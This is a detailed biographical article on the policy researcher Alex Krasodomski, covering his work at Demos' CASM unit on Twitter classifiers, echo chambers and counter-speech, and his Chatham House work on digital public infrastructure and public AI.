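# Alex Krasodomski: career and work from Demos to Chatham House

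## Who is Alex Krasodomski, and what posts has he held?

Alex Krasodomski, who has also published as Alex Krasodomski-Jones, is a British technology policy researcher. He directs the Digital Society Programme at Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, where his team studies technology and how to govern it. Until June 2022 he worked at Demos, another London think tank. He was a researcher there by 2015 and later directed its digital research unit, the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM).

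According to his Chatham House staff biography, Alex Krasodomski works on AI, emerging technology and "centres of tech power". His work includes helping states build the capacity to deal with technology and to cooperate over it. He also looks for feasible routes to global technology governance and ways to bring public technology to market.

### Demos, CASM, Chatham House and ISD

Demos is a think tank and charity founded in 1993. It calls itself cross-party, and it works with government departments, public agencies and other charities on subjects from schools to housing. CASM, which Demos' *Evidence on the Online Safety Bill* (2022) describes as the think tank's "dedicated digital research hub", handles digital policy.

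CASM is a partnership between Demos and the University of Sussex, according to Martin Cooper's *How politicians are learning from social media*, an article for the computing body BCS. It was meant to have computer scientists and social scientists interpret social media together. Its founding is usually dated to 2012, but *Carl Miller*, a Big Data World conference biography of one of the founders, gives 2011. According to the same biography, Miller founded a company called CASM Technology in 2014. Krasodomski is a co-founder of that company, an AI start-up that is easy to confuse with the research unit because their names are nearly identical.

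Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is much older and mainly studies relations between states. Many people know the name only from the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. Chatham House lists research fellows, research associates, associate fellows and a consulting fellow alongside the director in its Digital Society Programme.

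Krasodomski is also a fellow at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank whose researchers study extremism, hate and disinformation, much of it online. He worked on similar subjects in his first years at Demos.

### Researcher at Demos

His public biographies contain nothing about his education or any work before Demos.

The earliest dated record of him at the think tank is from 2015. *Alex Krasodomski Jones* is a speaker page for POINT, a conference on politics and technology that the Bosnian civic group Zašto ne runs in Sarajevo. It describes him as a CASM researcher who had worked on online extremism and digital politics, and whose advice to governments and businesses was about how to make "scientifically-defensible" use of social media. He spoke at a dinner panel on security and privacy on the internet. He had probably joined before that month, since he already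 had a body of work and clients to advise, but there is no firm date for his joining.

Krasodomski had joined Demos by 2015. Two of his later remarks could suggest an earlier date, but they don't establish one. In an interview with Cooper some time after the Brexit referendum of June 2016, he recalled that "around five years ago we watched the rise of social media" and saw in it a possible research tool. Five years before that interview would be about when Demos founded CASM. In October 2019 he told a parliamentary committee that "over the past five or six years, we as a research unit" had found it harder to follow what happened on the platforms. In both remarks "we" most naturally means Demos or CASM, and he may have been describing work that began before he arrived.

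Krasodomski was still a researcher on 6 February 2017, when he commented on a study of political Twitter in the Demos press release *Online "echo chambers" most prominent at the political fringes*. The release gives his title as "Researcher in the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media".

### Director of CASM

The earliest firm evidence that he was director of CASM is from 29 October 2019, when he introduced himself as its director at a House of Lords hearing (Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2019). He therefore took over sometime in the roughly 32 months after the press release.

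The tenure of his predecessor, the journalist and author Jamie Bartlett, might narrow that window. Second Home's *Are digital technology and democracy incompatible?* (2018), a notice for a talk on 26 April 2018, lists Bartlett as director of CASM. If that was correct on the day, Krasodomski became director in the 18 months before the Lords hearing. But Wikipedia's *Jamie Bartlett (journalist)* gives 2017 as the year Bartlett left the post. Neither source is strong evidence, because venues often reuse old speaker notes and an encyclopedia entry is second-hand. Even a certain date for Bartlett's departure would not settle when Krasodomski took over, since someone else could have run the unit in between. The wider range, from February 2017 to October 2019, is therefore more reliable.

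The Martens Centre, the think tank of the European People's Party, describes his role differently in *Alex Krasodomski-Jones*, an author note accompanying a policy brief on conspiracy theories. It says he "leads digital research" at Demos. This could be a plain-language description of the CASM directorship or refer to a job he held just before it. The note is undated, so it is unclear which.

As director, he spoke for the unit in Parliament. At the 2019 hearing he appeared alongside Caroline Elsom of the Centre for Policy Studies, a free-market think tank, and Rachel Coldicutt, who ran Doteveryone, a group campaigning for responsible technology. Asked how technology was shaping British democracy, he pointed to the speed of the news and the loss of a "common reality", the shared facts on which political compromise depends. He told the peers that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data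 protection regulator, was badly short of resources. When Elsom defended the platforms as a positive force, he asked who got to decide what "positive" meant. He thought Britain lacked an answer of its own, unlike Beijing, Moscow and Silicon Valley: "We do not have a vision for a good internet". He has continued to make that criticism in later jobs.

He also helped write *Written evidence submitted by Demos (OSB0159)*, which set out the think tank's case to Parliament on the Online Safety Bill, the proposed law on harmful content online. The listed authors are, in order, Ellen Judson, Krasodomski-Jones, Josh Smith, Ciaran Cummins and Akshaya Satheesh.

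### Research director, and departure in June 2022

By the time he left Demos, Krasodomski also had a more senior title. MIT Technology Review's *Alex Krasodomski*, a speaker page for a 2024 event, lists him as both "interim research director" of the think tank and director of CASM until June 2022. A think tank's research director usually oversees studies across the whole organisation, so the role would have taken him beyond digital policy.

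The date he also became research director is unknown. It was probably after October 2019, because he did not mention the post to the Lords that month, and people usually give their highest title when introducing themselves to a committee. He seems to have remained director of CASM as well. SNF Dialogues, a discussion series run by the Stavros Niarchos Foundation, a Greek philanthropic body, lists him as director of CASM until June 2022 and does not mention the research directorship.

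MIT Technology Review and SNF Dialogues both credit him with "more than a dozen major reports" on subjects such as election integrity, content moderation and digital regulation. Both link that figure to his time in the senior posts, which lasted five years at most. It is at least as plausible that the figure covers all his years at Demos, including those as a researcher.

### Chatham House

His first known post at Chatham House was senior research associate. He may have gone there straight from Demos, but the earliest dated page that places him there is for the MIT Technology Review event in 2024, so he appears to have arrived between June 2022 and that event. An undated SNF Dialogues page, written after he left Demos, also lists him in that post.

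He was then in the Digital Society Initiative, where he led work on digital public infrastructure (shared systems, such as identity or payments, on which public and private services run) and on sustaining open source software. His job also included "articulating, measuring, and advocating for an internet compatible with democracy", which is roughly what he had told the Lords was missing five years earlier. After changing employers, he seems to have worked on much the same subject at a larger scale, moving from what British regulators should do about platforms to what states can do together.

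He was programme director by 2 October 2025. He introduces himself by that title in the transcript of a public discussion on the state of AI (Chatham House, 2025), which he chaired. His guests were Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of the AI company Cohere and Simon Biggs of Anthropic. He was therefore promoted between the 2024 event and October 2025. The Initiative had also become a Programme by then, though it is unclear whether the two changes happened at the same time.

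He still held the post in 2026, when he took part in a Stavros Niarchos Foundation conference. His participant page, SNF Nostos' *Alex Krasodomski-Jones*, repeats the Chatham House staff biography almost word for word.

### Where the biographies differ

Aspen Digital, the technology arm of the Aspen Institute in the United States, also published a biography, *Alex Krasodomski*. It is undated, but it lists him as a senior research associate, so it predates his promotion.

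| Biography | Date | Surname | Last posts at Demos | Post at Chatham House | Fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNF Dialogues | Undated, after June 2022 | Krasodomski-Jones | Director of CASM | Senior research associate | Demos, ISD |
| MIT Technology Review | 2024 | Krasodomski | Interim research director; director of CASM | Senior research associate | ISD |
| Aspen Digital | Undated, after June 2022 | Krasodomski | Interim research director; director of CASM | Senior research associate | ISD |
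| Chatham House | Current | Krasodomski | Research director; director of CASM | Programme director | ISD |
| SNF Nostos | 2026 | Krasodomski-Jones | Research director; director of CASM | Programme director | ISD |

These five biographies are not independent sources. The MIT Technology Review and Aspen Digital texts are nearly identical, and so are those from Chatham House and SNF Nostos. In effect, there is an older standard biography and a newer one. The newer version drops "interim" from his title of "interim research director" at Demos and adds that he co-founded CASM Technology, which none of the earlier ones mentions. Demos may have confirmed him as research director before he left. More likely, someone shortened the title, as people do with old jobs, and in that case "interim research director" is more exact.

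Aspen Digital also misnames his team the "Data Society Initiative" in its page heading, though the paragraph below the heading correctly calls it the Digital Society Initiative.

He has used both Krasodomski and Krasodomski-Jones, and the two overlap in time. He was Krasodomski-Jones in the 2017 Demos press release, before the Lords in 2019 and at the 2026 conference, but his Twitter handle was already @akrasodomski in 2015. Chatham House now uses the shorter form, which suggests that he partly dropped "Jones" around the time he changed employers, though he has not publicly explained the change. Searches for his work need to include both names, particularly for the Demos years.

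### Fellowships

His ISD fellowship is better attested than his other one. It appears in the biography for the 2024 MIT Technology Review event, Chatham House's current biography, SNF Nostos's 2026 page and both undated texts. None of these gives a start date or describes what he does as a fellow.

Only SNF Dialogues describes Krasodomski as a Demos fellow, on an undated page from after June 2022. The claim is plausible, since think tanks often appoint departing senior staff as fellows, and it would mean that he kept a formal tie to Demos for a while after he left. No other biography mentions the fellowship, including the two most recent, which suggests that the tie has since lapsed.

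## What did he research at Demos?

At Demos, Krasodomski first studied what people said about politics on Twitter and Facebook, using software that sorted posts by meaning. In his last years there, he wrote more about how platforms should work and who should set their rules. He published nearly all of this work under the name Krasodomski-Jones.

### How CASM read millions of posts

CASM developed its method partly in response to a complaint from politicians. A company like Nike could already use marketing software to find out how people felt about its shoes, and Krasodomski told Cooper that Demos tried such tools on politics. Politicians liked the look of the results but would not use them because they did not know how accurate the data was, whom it represented or how the software worked.

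The software tools came from the University of Sussex. David Weir, a professor there, co-founded both CASM and Sussex's text analysis group, according to the university's *What's on WhatsApp*, and led the tools' development with Jeremy Reffin. Simon Wibberley, one of Weir's doctoral students, was lead developer of the program Method51, according to his author page at The Conversation. Wibberley, Reffin and Weir presented it to other computational linguists in *Method51 for Mining Insight from Social Media Datasets* (2014). Krasodomski used Method52, which appears to be Method51's successor.

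As far as the publications show, he did not help invent the method. Jamie Bartlett, Carl Miller, Weir, Reffin and Wibberley wrote *Vox Digitas*, the 2014 Demos report that his work cites for its methods, according to Experientia's *How EU leaders can listen to the views of their citizens*. Miller also promoted the approach in government, speaking on "social media science" to government economists and social researchers in September 2013, according to *Towards a social media science*, a page from Britain's National Centre for Research Methods.

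Researchers using this method have to make a new classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, for each question. *Optimising Agile Social Media Analysis* (Kober and Weir, 2015) describes a new dataset as a mass of mixed, unlabelled text for which no ready-made classifier exists.

*Signal and Noise* (Krasodomski-Jones, 2017) describes how Method52 classifies tweets. The software first collects tweets through Twitter's public data interface. An analyst chooses categories, such as "boo", "cheer" and "neutral", and labels some tweets by hand. The software then looks for words and pairs of adjacent words that go with each category, and uses them to label the rest.

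Suppose an analyst labels 50 tweets as cheers and 50 as boos. "Thanks" appears in 20 of the cheers and two of the boos, so it favours "cheer" by ten to one. "Shameful" appears in one cheer and nine boos, so it favours "boo" by nine to one. One simple kind of classifier multiplies these odds. For a tweet containing both words, it gets 10 × 1/9, or about 1.1 to one in favour of "cheer", which is nearly even. The classifier would also count a sarcastic "thanks for nothing" as a cheer.

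To find out how often the classifier goes wrong, analysts label about 100 more tweets, chosen at random, and keep them out of the training. They then compare the software's decisions with their own. Here is a second invented example, for a classifier that looks for abuse:

| | Analyst: abusive | Analyst: not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: abusive** | 15 | 10 |
| **Classifier: not abusive** | 5 | 70 |

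The classifier agrees with the analyst on 85 of 100 tweets, so its accuracy is 85 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 80 percent. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are abusive, here 15 of 25, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of abusive tweets that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. The F-score combines the two as 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

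If the same classifier ran on 10,000 similar tweets, it would flag 2,500 when the true number was 2,000. The total would be only a quarter too high, but two in five of the flagged tweets would be wrongly flagged. This is roughly why Krasodomski-Jones recommended such tools for judging the overall response to an MP but advised against using them to pick out individual messages. He argued that proportions tend to be accurate over a large enough dataset. That is true only when the wrongly flagged and missed tweets roughly cancel out, so more data would not correct a classifier that consistently mistakes sarcasm for praise.

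### CASM Technology

Miller is a partner in CASM Technology, the AI start-up he co-founded in 2014, according to his biography at the defence think tank RUSI. Krasodomski is also a co-founder, according to his Chatham House biography, which gives no date and does not describe his work at the company.

The earliest dated record of him at Demos is from a year after the company began. He may have been working with Miller by 2014, or he may have joined soon afterwards and become a "co-founder" in the looser sense that start-ups often use. It is unclear how the company and the research unit divided their work. *Signal and Noise* credits Method52 to "CASM technologists" at Sussex and does not mention the company.

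### What people tweeted at MPs

Krasodomski describes this method most fully in *Signal and Noise*, published in May 2017 with BCS, the computing institute. He wanted to know whether software could help MPs make sense of the messages they received. His team found active Twitter accounts for 562 of the 650 MPs and collected every tweet to or from them between 9 May and 18 August 2016, a period that included the Brexit referendum.

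They gathered 11.4 million tweets from 891,000 accounts, an average of 110,000 a day, with more than 400,000 on the day of the referendum result. Three MPs received an average of over 10,000 messages a day, while 18 received fewer than five. MPs sent 25,000 tweets. The report gives this as one for every 15 they received, but its totals work out to about one for every 450.

Simple filters removed most of the tweets. Keeping only English tweets without links, and dropping those from accounts outside the UK, left 3.7 million. Removing duplicates would have left 1.7 million.

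The team then ran two classifiers on the 3.7 million tweets. The first sorted them into boos, cheers and neutral messages, and labelled about one million as boos and 730,000 as cheers. Of the tweets to Conservative MPs that took a side, 67.5 percent were boos, compared with 49.2 percent for Labour and 38.4 percent for the SNP. An MP's number of followers was only weakly correlated with the response (0.37). For retweeting habits, the report gives a figure of -0.95 but says there was no correlation. The figure is probably a misprint, because it would mean an almost perfect inverse correlation.

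This classifier was not very good. Its accuracy was 66 percent, while labelling every tweet neutral would have scored about 52 percent by its own totals. The team also read 300 of the tweets it had labelled as boos or cheers, and put 55 under "misclassified/other". Krasodomski took this as a sign that the classifier might be better than its test score. But the check covered only tweets labelled as boos or cheers, so it could not reveal tweets wrongly labelled neutral.

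The second classifier detected abuse with 87 percent accuracy, but the test set held only about 100 tweets, so the margin of error from chance alone is about seven points either way. The team first narrowed the data to 478,000 tweets containing words from a list of insults, threats and swear words, which excluded abuse phrased in other words. The classifier labelled 188,000 tweets as abusive, or 5 percent of the 3.7 million. Six MPs received abuse in one tweet out of ten, and 34 received none. The worst day was 24 June, when the referendum result came in.

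Defining abuse was harder than detecting it. The analysts counted personal insults as abuse, but not forceful disagreement. When Krasodomski's team showed audiences five tweets that the algorithm had classified, some people thought all five were abusive and others thought none were. He concluded that anyone using such a tool should publish its definitions and error rates.

To make the results usable, the team built five linked dashboards. One gave an overview, one showed how MPs used Twitter and one showed what the public was sending them. Another displayed boos and cheers by party, gender and place, and the last tracked abuse. Selecting the SNP MP Mhairi Black, for example, brought up hashtags on Trident and women's pensions, while the national data was mostly about Brexit. Four MPs tried the prototypes, which the team also showed at three party conferences. The feedback was informal, so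 there is little evidence on whether a dashboard would change how an MP works.

The report also warns that political Twitter does not represent Britain, since its users are younger, better off and more urban. Krasodomski told Cooper that only about 6 percent of the population used it. *Signal and Noise* gives 13 million British users, which is closer to a fifth of the population, so he may have meant a narrower group, such as people who post regularly. His colleagues at CASM were working on the same problem, and concluded in *The Representivity Puzzle*, a 2015 Demos press release, that researchers should use online and offline evidence together. Journalism.co.uk reported in *How CASM is exploring new tools for Twitter analysis* that the unit was also developing methods with the pollster Ipsos MORI.

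### Echo chambers

Three months earlier, Krasodomski had used Twitter data to study whether people online mainly talked to those who agreed with them. *Talking to Ourselves* (Krasodomski-Jones, 2017) examined 2,000 users who openly supported the Conservatives, Labour, UKIP or the SNP. BCS paid for this study too.

All four groups favoured their own side, some much more than others. Demos found that 74 percent of the accounts Labour supporters replied to were also Labour, while the equivalent for Conservatives was 61 percent. UKIP and SNP supporters were the most closed. The ten accounts that SNP supporters retweeted most got 99 or 100 percent of their retweets from within the group, compared with 42 percent for the Conservatives' favourite accounts. News was more mixed, and BBC stories were popular in all four groups. BetaNews' *Democracy 'threatened' by the social media echo chamber* reported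 that Labour supporters shared Telegraph stories more often than Conservatives shared Guardian ones, by 16 percent to 11.

These percentages probably make the groups look more closed than they were. Of the accounts that Conservatives mentioned, 49 percent were Conservative, 26 percent UKIP, 14 percent Labour and 11 percent SNP. These figures add up to 100 percent, so they seem to leave out everyone who did not declare a party, which is most Twitter users. Demos acknowledged that few users publish their politics and that the study "effectively maps the networks of Twitter's 'political classes'". A control group with no declared party showed much less interest in news links or politicians.

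Krasodomski called the picture mixed. He thought most people would encounter a range of opinions online, but that the echo chamber effect still threatened compromise and a shared sense of reality. Cooper's article makes a bolder claim, which the study did not test, that "thought bubbles" may partly explain why some Remain supporters were shocked by the referendum result.

Later research suggests that few people live in echo chambers. Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank surveyed 2,000 British adults, a nationally representative sample according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Elizabeth Dubois*. The University of Oxford's *Social media and internet not cause of political polarisation* reports that they put about 8 percent at risk of being in an echo chamber, mainly people with little interest in politics who relied on a single medium for political news. This does not contradict Krasodomski's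 numbers, because he measured what committed partisans did on one platform, while Dubois and Blank studied ordinary adults' news habits across all media. But their finding weakens the inference from his data to a general threat to democracy.

Davis (2024) argues in *Finding a Connection Between Digital Communication, Echo Chambers and Polarization* that the newer consensus dismissed the problem too quickly. The dispute persists partly because researchers do not always agree on what an echo chamber is, as a literature review for the Reuters Institute points out.

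### Counter-speech on Facebook

His earliest known reports, written with Bartlett, were about counter-speech, which is when ordinary users respond to extreme or hateful posts with replies, jokes and campaigns. Facebook removed hate speech under its own rules, but plenty of unpleasant material did not break them. He and Bartlett looked at whether other users could deal with that material instead.

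For the first report, in October 2015, they compared almost 30,000 posts from 150 right-wing populist pages in the UK, France, Italy and Hungary with 2,364 posts from 26 counter-speech pages, according to Demos' *Enlist Social Media Users to Tackle Online Extremism* (2015). The data came from two months in late 2014. By those numbers, the populist pages averaged about 200 posts each and the counter-speech pages 91.

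Most counter-speech pages relied on parody and satire. On the populist pages, celebratory posts, such as those honouring the war dead, were the most popular, followed by angry ones. In Britain, the counter-speech pages were fewer and less active than the populist pages but got more shares and interactions. But the populist pages were much better at reaching people who did not already follow them, so the study recommended more and better counter-speech that people could share more widely.

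In *Counter-speech on Facebook*, Bartlett and Krasodomski-Jones (2016) then turned to speech against extreme Islamist ideas in the UK and France. They called counter-speech fast and flexible and noted that it left public debate open, but warned that some kinds could be counter-productive. Demos promised further studies on countries including India and Indonesia in *Counterspeech on Facebook*, its notice for the report.

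Facebook commissioned the series and had a stake in the findings, since it would have less to remove if users could handle borderline posts. Demos' *Counter-Speech on Facebook* reports that the company had already said publicly that it thought counter-speech was potentially more effective and more likely to succeed in the long run. The findings did not entirely support that view, but the first study measured activity and reach, which do not show whether extremists or anyone else changed their minds. Years later, Buerger and Wright (2021) found that only a few studies had tried to measure the effectiveness of counter-speech directly.

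### From posts to platforms

Krasodomski was interested in how platforms should work before 2019. *Signal and Noise* had argued that Twitter and Facebook were a poor fit for democratic politics and that Britain would probably need a dedicated platform. He was also first author of *Plugged in* (Krasodomski-Jones, Rudd de Oliveria and colleagues, 2018), a Demos report on social action through social media.

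In November 2018 he gave evidence to the Home Affairs Select Committee (2018) on hate crime and far-right extremism, alongside Chloe Colliver and Jacob Davey of ISD. The transcript lists him as "Research Lead" at Demos, so he probably became director of CASM between then and October 2019.

*Warring Songs*, which he wrote with Josh Smith, E. Jones, Ellen Judson and Miller, was published in May 2019 and dealt with organised manipulation. It reviewed 39 case studies from 19 countries. According to the summary in Information Literacy Weblog's *Information operations* (2019), it defined an information operation as a covert, coordinated and inauthentic attempt to manipulate what people see and hear, for political or social ends and without physical force. Krasodomski later helped write Demos's evidence on the Online Safety Bill, with Judson as the lead.

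They sorted the operations by four aims:

- to win people over to a view or a way of behaving
- to make opponents take less part
- to make discussion worse
- to make the available information worse

The report argued that not all of this is "fake news". Most of the cases involved deception, but the deception could be in the account as well as the content. A network of fake accounts, for example, can mislead people by spreading true stories. If that is right, fact-checking will miss a good deal, and platforms need to look at who is posting and how they coordinate. The taxonomy is useful for spotting tactics but cannot show how common each one is, since researchers can only study covert operations that someone has exposed.

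Carl Miller has continued this line of research at Demos. His *Information Warfare* describes a 2026 report he wrote with Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine on attempts to manipulate the AI models that people now ask for answers.

Krasodomski also worked on conspiracy theories. The Martens Centre lists *Suspicious Minds*, a policy brief on conspiracy theories and populism, among the publications he wrote or edited.

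His criticism of the platforms themselves is clearest in *Everything in moderation*, a paper attributed to him and dated to 2020, though its entry in the policy library APO gives neither an author nor a date. It identifies three failures in how platforms moderate content: a "democratic deficit" in how they run moderation, designs that make it hard for communities to moderate themselves, and, on most platforms, a lack of the norms that restrain people offline. The paper argues that governments would probably miss these failures because the debate over regulation was mostly about what people should and should not see.

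This is quite different from the abuse classifier of 2017. A better classifier would help a company remove posts more accurately, but users would still have no say over what counted as abuse. His audiences had been unable to agree on five tweets, which gave him good reason to care who makes that decision.

### The Good Web Project

The Good Web Project was his last major work at Demos. Its report, *The Good Web Project* (Krasodomski-Jones, 2022), was published on 26 May 2022, shortly before he left. It says that CASM had spent eighteen months asking what a good future for the web would look like, so the project began around the end of 2020. The project aimed to describe a web that would support liberal democracy. He argued that democracies were too busy listing the harms they wanted removed, while companies in Silicon Valley and the government in Beijing were building the internets they wanted.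 He had made much the same complaint to the Lords in 2019.

The project published several papers, but the summaries do not make clear who its outside partners or funders were. *Good foundations* examines the protocols beneath websites and apps, which are the technical rules by which computers exchange messages. It uses two examples to argue that changes to protocols affect the societies that form online, so democracies should take an interest in them. Another paper discusses how power should be divided between states, companies and individuals. It also counts machines as a source of power, including artificial intelligence and "trustless" systems, which are designed to work without a trusted intermediary.

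## What has he worked on at Chatham House?

At Chatham House, Krasodomski has mostly studied how states can build and shape technology, and where they must depend on companies or each other. His interest in this goes back to the Good Web Project, his last major work at Demos.

He does most of this work in the Digital Society Programme, which he now directs. Its stated aim is dialogue between "old and emergent centres of technology power", roughly governments and large technology companies. The team publishes research and brings the two sides together for candid discussion. Its subjects include AI governance, data security and disinformation, which he knew well from Demos.

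In June 2024 he led the team's research on digital public infrastructure, public AI, and how states and companies cooperate and compete to provide technology, according to his Chatham House author note. Public AI means AI systems that public bodies or communities build, fund or govern to serve the public, as an alternative to private ones. The note also lists him as a fellow of Demos, as SNF Dialogues does, so he still held the fellowship two years after leaving Demos.

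### Digital public infrastructure

His main publication on this subject is an October 2025 paper with Rowan Wilkinson and Isabella Wilkinson, colleagues who have worked with him since at least 2024. Isabella Wilkinson is a research fellow in the programme who studies the geopolitics of technology governance, according to her Chatham House page.

*The case for expanding digital public infrastructure* (Wilkinson, Wilkinson and Krasodomski, 2025) argues that governments should build a few shared systems for identity, payments and data transfers. A tax office and a bank, for example, could check someone's identity through the same system instead of each building its own. If the systems use open standards and open-source code, a government can also change supplier without starting again.

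The three authors think governments need the skills to shape technology "beyond regulation and rule-making". They recommend paying technical staff competitive salaries and choosing projects early, based on costs and benefits. They also apply the idea to the mandatory digital IDs the UK announced in 2025. The government's first use for the IDs was checking people's right to work. The authors consider this a concrete start but possibly too narrow, since the same system could support healthcare or tax.

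Linking more services to one ID also gives the state more power over personal data. The paper acknowledges this and suggests consent controls like those in an Indian scheme, where people choose which providers receive which information. These controls would help with optional sharing but do less about the parts of a mandatory ID that people cannot refuse.

### The 2024 essay collection

Krasodomski had already edited *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nine essays published in June 2024 as the first in a planned series. The essays cover subjects from African-language AI to the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Thomas Schneider, who wrote the essay on the treaty, chaired the committee that negotiated it.

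In his introduction, Krasodomski argues that company boards often make decisions before parliaments and regulators do, and that those decisions carry more weight. Companies therefore often set global standards on fundamental rights and social norms, whether they mean to or not. He thinks national governments have been slow to respond and international bodies slower still.

He calls existing AI governance "insufficiently incentivized, insufficiently resourced, insufficiently coordinated and insufficiently representative". He considers it unrepresentative partly because poorer countries have too little influence over the technology their citizens use. He wants new treaties and institutions, and he wants their negotiators to say what kind of world they are aiming for.

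He also criticises democracies for having "retreated into their comfortable roles as regulators and rule-makers". If they only write rules, he argues, authoritarian states will be the ones to work out what state-backed AI looks like. Democracies may also miss the chance to use AI to improve public services. He made a similar argument about the web in the Good Web Project.

In the foreword, Chatham House's director, Bronwen Maddox, points out that India shuts down internet access during unrest and that US export controls affect where companies build advanced chips. These examples complicate Krasodomski's account of slow governments and fast companies, because they show that some governments have plenty of power over technology companies. His criticism fits European democracies better than the US, India or China.

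Google Search funded the collection, and two of its ten contributors, Mira Lane and Stacey King, worked at Google. In their essay, they argue for cooperation between governments, companies and others, and for using existing laws where possible. The collection still included criticism of the industry, as in the essay on public AI, but Google was an awkward funder for a publication about the power of technology companies.

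Some of Krasodomski's former colleagues also appear. Elliot Jones, a former CASM researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote about a possible "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva. It would need its own computing power and privileged access to companies' models. Jones is probably the "E. Jones" who worked on *Warring Songs* with Krasodomski in 2019. The acknowledgements list Carl Miller, Ellen Judson and both Wilkinsons.

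### A BBC for AI

Brandon Jackson, a product specialist who had studied how the public took to radio, wrote the collection's most detailed plan for public AI. He proposed a British AI Corporation (BAIC), modelled on the BBC, though he said in a footnote that it needed a better name.

The plan depends on trust. Jackson argues that AI will raise productivity only if people trust it enough to use it in daily life. In a 2023 YouGov poll, only 18 percent of Britons trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 14 percent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. Britons were similarly wary of radio when the BBC began in 1922. The BBC took a share of the income from every radio set sold, so it had to make programmes people wanted to hear.

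The public could hold Jackson's corporation to a charter committing it to build AI that strengthens "fairness, honesty and creativity throughout the UK". The corporation would pay cultural institutions for training data, make it easier for businesses to switch between AI models, and compete for government contracts. If one of its products made life less fair, the corporation could charge more for that product or switch it off.

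The government would provide about £250 million to start with. Jackson's example is a team of 500 people on an average salary of £100,000 for five years:

500 × £100,000 × 5 = £250 million

This spends the whole sum on salaries, leaving nothing for computers, data or offices. Jackson therefore wants the corporation to have preferential access to the public supercomputers that Britain was building. After the first few years, the corporation's income would come mainly from people and organisations using its products.

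The BBC is a looser precedent than this suggests. Radio manufacturers owned the original British Broadcasting Company, which became a public corporation with a royal charter only in 1927. Jackson's plan combines the income model of the early company with the charter of the later corporation.

Krasodomski published the plan but did not endorse it by name. His introduction asks only for "new corporate models", among other things.

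### Could public AI work?

£250 million is very little by the standards of the AI industry. Private investors put $109.1 billion into US AI and $4.5 billion into UK AI in 2024, according to figures in Chatham House's later work on middle powers. Jackson's seed money for five years would be roughly 0.3 percent of what US AI companies raised in 2024.

Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, can save money, but Tan, Vincent and colleagues warn in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that they are not enough, because someone still has to pay to adapt, run and oversee them. The paper argues for public infrastructure for those tasks. Joshua Tan, the first author, has also worked on a plan for several countries to share the cost. The workshop notice *What is Public AI?* calls it "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker, and describes a leading AI laboratory built on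 countries' existing national projects.

A Chatham House comment on the US–China AI race (2025) concedes that public AI "may be a moonshot", but adds that it may be the only real path to control over the technology. It cites India and Brazil, which built digital identity and payment systems for a fraction of what richer countries had spent. The comparison is limited because those systems cost much less to build than a leading AI model. Cost seems a decisive objection to a British rival to the largest AI companies, but a much weaker one to a smaller body that adapts existing models for schools or hospitals.

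The state's technical competence is also a problem. Jackson admits that the British state has largely stopped building technology and buys it from contractors instead, which has led to failures such as the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers using evidence from faulty Fujitsu software. Jackson proposes a separate body that can pay market rates. Harvard's Ash Center recommends recruiting technical staff into government and training existing civil servants, so that agencies outsource less.

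Swiss public institutions launched their own language model, Apertus, in 2025, which shows that public bodies can build a working model. But Jackson's corporation would also need large numbers of people to choose its products over commercial ones. It would have to hire people to achieve that on an average salary of £100,000, well below what the leading laboratories pay experienced researchers.

Political independence looks harder to secure. A government that starts an AI corporation might press it to promote certain views, or cut its support when it causes embarrassment. Jackson relies on the charter and on income from users to limit ministers' influence. But under the plan the corporation would also sell to government departments, and a large customer can apply pressure just as a funder can. Income from users also rewards popular products, while Jackson wants the corporation to avoid pursuing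 whatever is most profitable or amusing.

The Ash Center asks for political oversight and public participation through democratic processes. That would make public AI more accountable, but it would also give politicians more ways to interfere. Proponents would need to say which decisions ministers may make, and Jackson's essay does not go into that detail.

### The Public AI Network and AI Palace

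Jackson and Krasodomski knew each other through the Public AI Network, a coalition that began in 2023. It helps researchers coordinate their work and supports policymakers who want to build public AI, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Network* (2024).

Krasodomski was a fellow of the network by June 2024, but he does not seem to have founded it. Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025) traces the network to conversations between Joshua Tan, Nick Garcia and SJ Klein at a camp in the Californian redwoods in summer 2023. Tan had co-founded Metagov, a laboratory for designing institutions, and later became chief technology officer of the public-interest AI organisation Current AI, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

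The three met again later that summer at AI Palace, a workshop where they began planning the network's white paper. Attendees sent in questions beforehand, including whether open and decentralised AI was viable, how start-ups could make money from it and what new institutions advanced AI might need (AI Palace, 2023). Krasodomski's 2024 author note lists him as a co-organiser of AI Palace but gives no year, so it is unclear whether he helped to run that first workshop.

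He was certainly involved by November 2023. Two weeks after the British government's AI Safety Summit, he organised an evening event in London with Jackson, Tan and the writer Laurie Penny. Fifty-five people attended, and Metagov's *Public & Civic AI Social* (2023) lists "What does it mean to create a public option for AI?" among the questions for discussion. Jackson's essay appeared seven months later, and Krasodomski thanked Tan and the network in the same collection.

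The Public AI Network (2024) released its white paper, *Public AI*, at the Library of Congress in August 2024. By October 2025 the network had more than 350 members. Alek Tarkowski, another contributor to Krasodomski's collection, continued the argument in Germany with a white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, also called *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025). Jackson was one of the paper's reviewers.

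### Sovereign AI for middle powers

By 2026 Krasodomski was writing about a more limited kind of control. In February he and his colleagues Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval and the two Wilkinsons published a paper on middle powers, countries that want to influence AI but cannot compete with the US and China.

In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) ask how middle powers can achieve "sovereign AI", the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with their own interests. They read national strategies and used informal, anonymous interviews with people building sovereign AI in several countries to help check their reading.

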